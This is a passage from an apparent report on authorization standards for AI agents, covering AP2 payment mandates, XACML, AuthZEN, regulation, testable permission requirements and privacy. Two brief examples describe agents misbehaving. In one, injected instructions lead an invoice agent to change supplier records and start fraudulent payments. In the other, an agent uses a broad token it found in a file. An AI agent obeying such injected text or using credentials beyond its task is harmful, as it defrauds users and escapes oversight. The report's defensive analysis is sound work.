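| Company that holds the user's payment details and, in some cases, the card network | Payment Mandate | The agent may pay for this purchase |
| Merchant's payment processor | Payment credential | It covers this purchase and no other |

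If the user will be absent, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which contain constraints instead of a finished purchase. For the invoice, the constraints might be one named supplier and a maximum of 480 euros. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. The agent later signs the finished mandates, and each party checks them against the user's constraints.

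AP2 requires anyone who adds a new kind of constraint to publish both its fields and the procedure for evaluating it. Rich Authorization Requests leaves this to each service. Under AP2, two companies that support a constraint on the amount should therefore agree on whether it is a maximum. Each mandate type also has a version number that software must match exactly, so its meaning can't change under the same name, as happened with `ReadTransactionsDetail`.

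The protection against paying twice seems weaker. An agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule works only if the agent follows it, even though the designers consider the agent a potential attacker. The company that holds the payment details could fix this by recording which open mandates it has already accepted.

A valid signature may not come from the user, because AP2 lets the parties rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's credential. The signature then shows that the agent's developer vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the developer and the user later disagree.

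AP2 also works poorly for emailed invoices. The supplier would have to provide a signed description of the purchase, which a PDF doesn't include. A fraudster with their own merchant account could sign one too, so the user would still need to name the right supplier in the constraints or notice the wrong one on the screen.

### Liability and the FIDO Alliance's work

AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. According to its documentation, it is meant to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hash of the purchase and compare both mandates with the receipts. This could show, for example, that the user approved 480 euros but the merchant charged 4,800.

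The evidence is less useful if the agent stayed within the constraints but chose the wrong product. Every signature would be valid, and someone would still have to decide whether the user, the agent's developer or the merchant should pay. Version 0.2 excludes the details of dispute resolution, how long anyone must keep the mandates and how to retrieve them. It also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it wouldn't cover the chain from the office assistant to the bookkeeping agent and the payment agent.

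Card networks can fill the gap on liability, because banks and merchants have to accept their rules to handle card payments. In 2015, the networks in the United States moved liability for counterfeit-card fraud to whichever side had not adopted chip cards. That gave banks and merchants a reason to adopt them without a law requiring it. A network could similarly make merchants liable for agent purchases they accept without a valid mandate.

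The standard is now with the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that it would develop specifications for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to let users authorize and control what agents do for them. According to the alliance, members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group that works on how agents authenticate. Having both large card networks in charge of the payments group improves the chances of adoption, though merchants might reasonably worry about who will write the liability rules.

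FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a starting point that the payments group will evaluate and develop further. In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still described the central problem as unresolved. He writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that merchants and banks can't reliably tell a legitimate agent purchase from a malicious one. Even so, Mastercard's Agent Pay already supports agent purchases in travel and retail, and Visa has reported that agent purchases moved from pilots to real deployment within a year. Neither fact shows how many of these purchases use a signed mandate.

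### XACML, a policy language for every field

The standards body OASIS designed the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) to express the access rules of any organization. A company could use it to write "finance staff may pay invoices under 500 euros during office hours" and keep that rule outside its payment software. When someone tries to pay an invoice, the software requests a decision from a policy engine.

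XACML 3.0 came out in January 2013. That May, *XACML is dead* (2013), by the research firm Forrester, predicted the end of the standard. Forrester found that many large companies had written their own authorization engines and would have to rebuild existing applications to use XACML. Users often couldn't find out why the engine had refused them access. XACML also assumed that a company managed all its users centrally, while OAuth was simpler and already worked on phones. Gartner, a rival firm, disputed the prediction, according to The Register's *Analysts brawl over 'death' of markup language* (2013).

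Forrester based its prediction on conversations with vendors and customers and gave no count of XACML's users. But WSO2 agrees with much of the diagnosis, even though it has a product that includes an XACML engine and so has a reason to promote the standard. The product's documentation, *Access Control*, attributes most organizations' lack of interest in XACML to poor understanding, difficult implementation, slow performance and complex policies.

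Simpler software might have solved those problems, but it would not have given organizations shared definitions. In a 2016 discussion on the XACML committee's mailing list, Martin Smith listed obstacles to this kind of access control, including the lack of an institution through which organizations could agree on what counts as a "physician" or a "medical record". Hal replied in *NCCOE discussion and impediments (to XACML and ABAC adoption)* that such agreement was not going to happen and that any system that depended on it would fail, because "policies are local with rare exceptions". Hal added that by far the most common form of access control was code inside each application.

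Hal seems to have been too pessimistic about medical records, since FHIR defines their parts and most US systems now support permissions based on those parts through SMART on FHIR. But SMART scopes still leave each hospital to decide who counts as a physician and who should see a record, which is consistent with Hal's point about local policies.

### AuthZEN and the question put to a policy engine

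AuthZEN, a working group at the OpenID Foundation, kept XACML's division between applications and policy engines but dropped the common policy language. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardize only the question an application asks and the answer it receives. For the invoice, the bank's payment software might ask:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "user", "id": "account-holder" },
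  "action":   { "name": "pay_invoice",
                "properties": { "payee": "Supplier", "amount": 480 } },
  "resource": { "type": "account", "id": "business" },
  "context":  { "agent": "office-assistant" }
}
```

The policy engine returns `"decision": true` or `"decision": false`. Because the software queries the engine at the time of payment, rule changes take effect immediately. A company could also replace its policy engine without rewriting its payment software.

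AuthZEN requires each action to have a name but doesn't supply a list of names, so the bank chose `pay_invoice` and another bank could choose `send_money`. An engine can also attach conditions to an approval, such as notifying the account's owner. An application that doesn't understand the conditions may reject the decision but doesn't have to, so a payment could go ahead without the notification.

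OpenID Foundation members approved the standard by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). Twelve implementations took part in an early interoperability test in May 2024 (Brossard, *Updates from AuthZEN*), and the Dutch government has its own version (Logius, *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*). These are some signs of use, but they don't show how many organizations rely on the standard every day.

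The group is also writing a profile for MCP called COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN". *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) has each tool declare which of its inputs identify the resource and which provide context. A gateway between the client and the server can then turn any call into an AuthZEN request. The client can also use the declaration to learn which inputs matter for authorization before it calls the tool. But the server's operator writes the declaration, just as it writes the tool's description.

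COAZ deliberately does not standardize the names of actions. In a February draft, the action was the tool's own name unless the server declared another. *Updated COAZ proposal* (Auto De Medeiros, 2026) defends this choice because most MCP tools sit in front of existing systems with their own permissions. A tool that opens files can reuse the file system's rules, whereas a standard name would force every server to translate it. This should make adoption easier, but a user still couldn't write one rule for payments and apply it at every bank. COAZ was still a draft when *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced its latest version on 31 July.

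A companion draft covers requests that need approval. In an example from the OpenID Foundation (2026), an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set limit. The engine replies that the payment needs approval, and the agent keeps a reference to the request. After a manager approves, the engine applies the policy again before the payment goes ahead. In A2A, by contrast, the receiving agent's developer could decide what an approval permits.

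AuthZEN may eventually connect with fields that have their own vocabularies. Its plans for 2026 included work with HL7 and Open Banking standards, according to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN shows enterprise readiness at Gartner IAM Summit*. A hospital's policy engine could then receive a standard authorization request for a resource type that FHIR already defines.

### Which conditions mattered

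Four conditions could explain why some fields agreed on permissions. Calendar software, which shares WebDAV's permissions and a definition of an appointment, is a useful comparison because no regulator was involved:

| Case | Few types of action | Shared data model | Assigned liability | Body that can require support or exclude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART on FHIR in the US | Yes | Yes | Not by the standard | Yes, through certification | Common permissions for reading records |
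| Open banking payments | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law | Yes, through licenses and orders to banks | Approval of one amount to one payee |
| Calendars | Yes | Yes | No | No | Common permissions |
| AP2 | Yes | Partly | Left to payment networks | Potentially, the card networks | Common mandates, still in development |
| XACML | No | No | No | No | Common rule language, limited use |
| AuthZEN | No | No | No | No | Common question and answer |

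A shared data model seems closest to being a requirement for standardizing permissions. Every field with settled permissions has one, and the two general-purpose standards don't. WebDAV's permissions see limited use in ordinary file sharing, which suggests that a short list of actions isn't enough by itself.

Regulators seem to matter more for getting permissions adopted than for getting agreement on what they mean. SMART's scopes existed before certification required them, and calendar programs agreed on permissions without a requirement. But the US rule led most record systems to adopt features that had been optional. A company that gains little from narrower permissions probably needs a similar requirement before it will support them.

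The evidence on liability is harder to interpret. The standards for health apps and calendars established common permissions without assigning liability, but those permissions mostly cover viewing and editing information. Open banking is the only settled case that involves moving money, and it has all four conditions, so it can't show which ones a payment standard could omit.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest which permissions might be standardized next. For the office assistant, permission to search mail is a better candidate than permission to open files. Mail programs already use the same definitions of sender, recipient and date, so a permission to read only messages from `billing@supplier.example` could mean the same thing at every provider. A permission to open only purchase orders would be harder to standardize because file servers have no comparable way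 to identify them.

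## What standards bodies could require

A standards body's rules are voluntary until a customer, a regulator or a large platform makes compliance a condition of doing business. That condition works only if someone outside the company can test whether a product complies. Outsiders could already test several basic rules for agents' permissions, including expiry times and a ban on delegating more authority than the delegator holds. They could not test a rule that every agent must have the right permissions for its task.

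### How a specification becomes an obligation

MCP and A2A are voluntary specifications. A company can run an MCP server without the authorization part, and the protocol's maintainers can do nothing about it.

A conformance mark adds a test and a label for products that pass, but it works only if buyers care about the label. USB-IF's program for USB authentication has had little visible effect, whereas government incentives made certification the norm for US health record systems.

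Purchasing rules can have a similar effect. US federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use products validated against FIPS 140, a NIST standard, so companies that want federal customers submit their products for testing. A government or a large bank could likewise refuse to buy an office assistant that stores long-lived keys.

Regulators can go further. The EU's payment rules already make banks tie a customer's approval to one amount and one payee. More often, EU law states a general requirement and leaves the details to a harmonized standard. Once the European Commission has published a reference to that standard, the law presumes that products following the standard meet the requirements it covers.

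European law covers agents' permissions only in general terms. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, requires protection against unauthorized access, for example through authentication and access management. This requirement applies to an assistant a customer installs, but mostly not to a service that runs only on its provider's computers. The act doesn't mention delegation between agents or set a maximum lifetime for tokens. The AI Act has rules on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity for systems it classifies as high-risk, but paying an office's invoices isn't one of the uses it lists. A harmonized standard could supply the missing details, though neither law specifically calls for them.

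### Mandatory to implement, mandatory to use

RFC 3365, the IETF's 2002 policy on strong security, separates what a product must contain from what its operator must switch on. The policy goes back to a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts. Some governments restricted exports of strong encryption at the time, and participants agreed that IETF standards should use the best security available regardless of national policies.

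RFC 3365 requires IETF protocols to include strong security even if their designers expect them to run only on closed networks, because a successful protocol tends to spread to the open internet, as MCP did within months. But the RFC lets operators turn security off, since a closed network may not need it and the extra processing can reduce performance.

MCP isn't an IETF standard, so RFC 3365 doesn't bind it. If its maintainers adopted the same approach, every product for remote connections would have to support OAuth, but a public weather server could leave it turned off. The bank could then count on every customer's assistant being able to get a token. This wouldn't have protected the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found open to anyone, because its operator could have left OAuth turned off too.

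A useful middle course is to require products to ship with authorization switched on. Operators could still disable it, but would have to do so deliberately. Requiring operators to use authorization is harder, because someone has to check running servers and act on the results. The IETF doesn't do that, but customers, regulators and platforms can.

### Where the work stood at the end of 2026

NIST is well placed to influence federal purchasing, but its agent project isn't writing binding requirements. Booth and colleagues took comments on their February concept paper until 2 April. NIST plans to produce a practice guide showing how to build an example system from commercial products. The project's first phase covers agents inside organizations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it could help an employer control its own office assistant, but not a bank that receives a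 payment order from an assistant it has never dealt with.

In an August blog post, NIST acknowledged that consumer agents are the harder case, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. It argued that people will keep giving agents their passwords unless the secure method is also easy. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the follow-up NIST had promised on principles for agent design, appeared on 27 October. It is also a blog post, so neither document is binding.

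*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft from July, is the closest thing to a common baseline. It combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. Its six authors work at companies that include OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The draft uses "must" and "must not" often, but its intended status is informational, and it expires on 7 January 2027 unless they renew it.

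The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, approved its guide for companies, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), in March. In one of the guide's examples of failure, an invoice agent has broad access to financial systems. Injected instructions lead it to change supplier records and start fraudulent payments, and the logs show only a shared technical account. The OpenID Foundation (2026) described a related problem in its March reply to NIST: people expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

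A separate IETF proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), is about reconstructing what agents did. In May, Kühlewind asked for a session on forming a working group, which would define common records of who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. Today, each company's logs capture only part of this. Thomas Fossati objected that the proposal overlapped considerably with existing groups, including those on OAuth and workload identity (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026).

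The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's history in its *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). AUDIT did get a session at the November meeting in San Francisco, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which Wood (2026), in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, describes as an initial discussion of a topic that may be ripe for new work. Even if the proposal were well received, the standard would still have to be written.

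### Eight requirements and how to test them

These drafts contain versions of most of the following requirements, but rarely in a testable form. The table suggests a test for each.

| Requirement | What a tester would do | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication for remote servers | Call a tool that handles private data without a token | The server refuses |
| Denial by default | Add a tool, write no rule for it, and call it with an otherwise valid token | The server refuses |
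| Short-lived tokens bound to holder and recipient | Copy a token, then try it without the holder's key, at another server and after its expiry | All three attempts fail |
| A named operation in every request | Ask an agent to settle an invoice without naming an operation, then name "record invoice" and ask for a payment | The agent rejects the first request and makes no payment on the second |
| Attenuation on delegation | Request a delegated token with an extra scope or a later expiry | The authorization server refuses or removes the excess |
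| A revocation deadline | Withdraw a permission and keep trying to use it at every company in the chain | Every attempt after the deadline fails |
| A common approval message | Approve a payment of 480 euros, then submit one for 481 | The bank refuses |
| A decision log | Make one payment, attempt another that the bank refuses, then alter a record | An outsider can reconstruct both events and detect the change |

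**Authentication for remote servers** would probably have the quickest effect, since about 40% of the live MCP servers in the survey by Zhou and colleagues had none. The Coalition for Secure AI requires authentication at every step of a chain of agents. Whoever runs the server has to do the extra work, which may be enough to discourage someone from publishing a weekend project. Public information should be exempt, but an outside tester can't always tell which data is meant to be public. Operators could therefore label their public tools, and any unlabeled tool that responded without a token would fail the test.

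**Denial by default** guards against a different oversight, in which a developer adds a tool and forgets to restrict it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends milder restrictions for unknown agents, such as read-only access, which could still expose a customer database. Most of the burden falls on developers, because their products will refuse some legitimate requests until someone writes the missing rule. The requirement wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the token the agent found explicitly allowed everything in the account.

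**Short-lived, bound tokens** would have helped more in that case. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent credential to have an expiry time and recommend a short one, but don't say how short. The length matters because a token stolen at a random moment stays usable, on average, for half its lifetime. That is about two months for the four-month tokens that members of the OpenID Foundation had seen, and five minutes for a ten-minute token. Binding a token to its holder's key should make it useless to a thief who hasn't also stolen the key.

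This requires developers to manage keys and renew tokens, and older services may need replacing. In the meantime, the Coalition for Secure AI accepts frequently replaced API keys for simple, low-risk jobs, whereas Kasselman and colleagues reject static keys for agents altogether. They also say the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials. A tester could check part of this by planting a fake token in the agent's credential store and searching for it in everything the model receives. The rule wouldn't cover a token left in an ordinary file, which is where the PocketOS agent found one.

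Standards bodies could require every request to name the operation it asks for. MCP tool calls already do this, so the change would mainly affect A2A. AGNTCY has proposed a field for the operation, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends Rich Authorization Requests for describing concrete operations. A standard could require the client to use a skill ID from the receiving agent's Agent Card, so it wouldn't have to choose the names itself. It could also require the receiving agent to do nothing beyond that skill. A policy engine could then block a payment before any model interpreted the invoice.

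This would make A2A somewhat less flexible. The assistant may not know whether it needs a payment or a correction until the bookkeeping agent has read the PDF. It could name "review invoice" first and then send a second request for the payment, which adds a step but also creates a natural point for approval.

**Attenuation** has the clearest backing. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's rule, delegated access should narrow at each step and must not exceed what the delegating party may do. Comparing any two permissions is impossible without shared definitions, but a standard could start with the comparisons that don't need them:

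```
scopes(new)     ⊆  scopes(old)
expiry(new)     ≤  expiry(old)
uses(new)       ≤  uses(old)
handovers(new)  ≤  handovers(old) − 1
```

OAuth scopes only add access, so a token with fewer scopes than the original can't give its holder anything new, whatever the scope labels mean, if both tokens come from the same authorization server and apply to the same service. Suppose the assistant holds `accounts:read` and `payments:write` until Friday, for five uses and two handovers. It could give the bookkeeping agent `payments:write` until midnight, for one use and one handover. The bank's software could check the scopes, expiry, uses and handovers without a person or a model interpreting them.

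This protection is modest, because `payments:write` still doesn't limit the amount. It also stops at the boundary between authorization servers, where a company may substitute its own credential. The Coalition for Secure AI separates an agent's own rights from those it exercises for someone else, which suggests a partial solution. Standards could require each request to identify which of the two it uses, a distinction Tymshare's compiler had no way to make. The accounting firm's agent could still consult the firm's ledger, but the payments company could see if the agent was paying a bill with the firm's authority instead of the user's.

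**A revocation deadline** also needs to be a specific length of time. Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive a revocation notice to enforce it "without undue delay", which a tester can't measure. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking one delegation also invalidate those that depend on it, but testing this would require a time limit too.

A service can meet a 60-second deadline by accepting only tokens that last no more than a minute, by checking with the authorization server at least once a minute, or by receiving a notice when something changes. Checking can put a heavy load on the authorization server, since a million tokens each checked once a minute would generate about 16,700 checks a second. Someone also has to decide what happens if that server goes down. Refusing every payment would protect users from revoked tokens but also block legitimate ones, so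 a bank and a photo site might reasonably choose differently. A single deadline for all services would therefore be a mistake, but a standard could require each service to publish its own, which buyers could test.

**A common approval message** would stop agents from rewording payment details when passing along an approval request. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the assistant's own window as sufficient authorization. They require the agent to turn it into a permission that the authorization server issues, for example by having the bank send a request to the user's phone. They acknowledge that the existing standard for such requests fits badly when the need for approval arises partway through a task, because it assumes that the client starts them.

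A common approval message could contain the agent's identity, the named operation, its exact inputs, an expiry time and a limit of one use. The fields for a payment would still have to come from payment standards. Banks and agent developers would have to build the approval screens, and users would have to give them attention. Because of the consent fatigue that NIST describes, the standard should specify what an approval looks like without requiring one for every action.

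**A decision log** prevents few failures directly, but it would let the bank, the user and the accounting firm establish what happened. Kasselman and colleagues list the minimum contents:

- the agent, and the user or system it acted for
- the resource or tool, the action requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the transaction or request
- any assessment of risk that affected the decision
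- any later withdrawal of access and the reason for it

They also require that later changes to the records be detectable. Each company has to store and protect its own records, which costs more as agents make more calls.

The list has no entry for the user's original instruction. A complete log could show that the bank allowed a payment of 4,800 euros without showing that the user had asked for 480. AUDIT proposes connecting records to what the user intended, which would help settle a dispute over the amount but would also put more private information in the log. The field for the user may also be inadequate. According to South, identity systems need to handle agents that act for several users at once. A shared office assistant, for example, might combine instructions from two users in one payment.

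### Requirements that would probably fail

A single permission vocabulary for all services would have to cover everything from deleting a database to reading a heart rate, and unrelated services would gain little from sharing it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that their specification not define even a format for policies, because policies depend heavily on local rules and risks.

A rule defining the right permission for every task would fail because testers would need to know what the right permission was. For "settle the attached invoice", one tester might expect permission to pay, and another might expect permission to record the debt and ask before paying. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent to translate its task into specific access requests before it asks for authorization, but their draft does not cover how. A standard can require that the permission be explicit and that the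 bank enforce it, but deciding whether it matches what the user wanted still takes judgment.

Requiring human approval for every action would probably do harm, although compliance would be easy to test. In Anthropic's experiment, testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many prompts. A product could pass the compliance test while prompting users so often that they stop reading the prompts.

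### The risk of choosing too early

MCP's history is the best argument for waiting. If a government had made the March 2025 version a purchasing requirement, suppliers would have had to keep supporting automatic client registration, which the maintainers are now phasing out.

This argument is much weaker against rules about results. "A stolen token must not work at another server" would have been a sensible requirement in 2025 and still is, whichever technique a product uses. The tests for expiry, recipient and attenuation also check results. A common approval message is different because products must agree on its exact format to exchange it. It would be better for several companies to try exchanging it first, as Farrell suggested for the wider problem of passing authorization between agents.

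Large vendors could also gain from these requirements. The Coalition for Secure AI tells companies to build on the identity systems they already have, which is sensible for a large company but also favors the vendors of those systems. Several people who wrote the July draft work for companies in that market. This doesn't make their advice wrong, and much of it relies on open standards. But a company with a compliance department can afford certification far more easily than a developer working alone.

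Free test software would reduce this advantage, especially if developers could run it themselves and publish the results. The requirements could also depend on what a server can do, so that a hobbyist with a public weather server would have to prove almost nothing. The Coalition for Secure AI already varies its controls by an agent's capabilities and the sensitivity of what it can reach. An agent that answers common questions gets basic controls, and one that handles money gets the full set.

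### Traceable agents and private lives

Identifiers that let an investigator trace a payment could also let others track the person who ordered it. In the December post, Flanagan describes someone whose agent looks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show visits to several airline sites, but the agent's requests could reveal the condition, the budget and the interview. No single company needs to know all three.

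Flanagan also points out that an agent can sometimes prove its authority without naming the person who granted it. The bank has to know whose account it is debiting, but the supplier only needs to know that someone has paid invoice 2291, and the bookkeeping agent may only need to know which client it is working for. A standard that put the user's identity in every message would disclose far more than these checks require.

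PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government still lacked a unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies. Such a system raises fewer privacy concerns for agents working inside government, since an agency already knows who its staff are. Extending it to personal assistants would create a new way to connect their users' activities.

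In the July draft, Kasselman and colleagues recommend minimizing personal information in tokens and prohibit exposing a user's identity to unrelated services. But they also want agents and users to have stable identifiers so that auditors can trace actions across services. One of their privacy measures is a token with no readable details, so the service has to query the authorization server to interpret it. This hides information from the service but can reveal to the authorization server when and where the user's agent is active.

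A better compromise might be to give each task a new random identifier. The bank, the accounting firm and the payments company would each log it, and combine their records only if someone disputed the payment. Next month's invoice would have a different identifier, so the supplier couldn't use the identifiers to link the two invoices. The bank could link them because it knows its customer, but it would know about both payments anyway. This method would make it harder to detect an agent that misbehaves slightly across hundreds of tasks, but for ordinary users the added privacy probably outweighs that drawback.

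### Compliance on paper

Kasselman and colleagues leave the criteria for compliance to each organization and recommend auditing an agent's behavior against that organization's policy. A company whose policy let its assistant make any payment could therefore pass its audit while giving the assistant a token for unlimited payments. This is hard to avoid in a general framework, but the bank would learn very little from a certificate of conformity unless the certificate also required a minimum policy.

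Testing a server's behavior is more informative than reviewing its documentation. A tester who sends the same one-time code twice will catch a server that accepts it both times, whatever the documentation says. But the server may change the following week, so a mark based on one test could soon be out of date. Repeated automated tests would help, provided the operator couldn't recognize the tester and respond differently.

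A developer can comply honestly with these requirements without limiting an agent's access. For example, a developer may create one scope that covers every tool and publish it as the minimum. The attenuation test would still pass because the permissions never expanded. Standards can make such choices visible, for example by requiring a warning or a report when a permission has no practical limit, but a bank or an employer still has to refuse that permission.

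### What platforms can enforce

Platforms could apply these tests sooner than legislators could. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft made authentication a condition of delivering email, and the companies that run AI applications have similar power over MCP servers. Before listing a server in its directory, an application could call the server's tools without a token and then with an expired one. It could repeat both tests every week. It could also request only the scopes a task needs, or warn users about servers that offer only one broad scope.

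Cloud providers can reach operators who never apply for a listing. If a provider's standard setup for a new MCP server refused requests without credentials, someone running a weekend test would be protected without having read the specification. NIST wants this kind of easy, secure path, and operators could still choose to open a server to the public.

App stores are less suited to the job. They can check whether an assistant keeps its keys in protected storage or asks for access to the whole phone, but they review only the program on the device. The remote server behind it can add a payment tool without a new version of the app.

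Platforms can also enforce only what they can observe. An email provider can check every message it delivers. An AI application sees its own assistant's requests but may not see the bookkeeping agent pass the task to a payment agent. The bank's authorization server can check attenuation for the tokens it issues, and the bank can refuse an agent that presents a broader token. For the 480-euro invoice, the bank is therefore a more useful enforcer than the application or the app store.

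A company that runs both an assistant and the directory of approved servers has an incentive to write rules that favor its own products. Even well-meant rules can shut out honest parties, as happened to some email forwarders. A platform that removes a small accounting firm's server could cut the firm off from most of its customers' assistants within a day. Published tests, advance notice and a way to appeal would make that power easier to accept. None of these requires a new protocol, and a standards body could write the tests.
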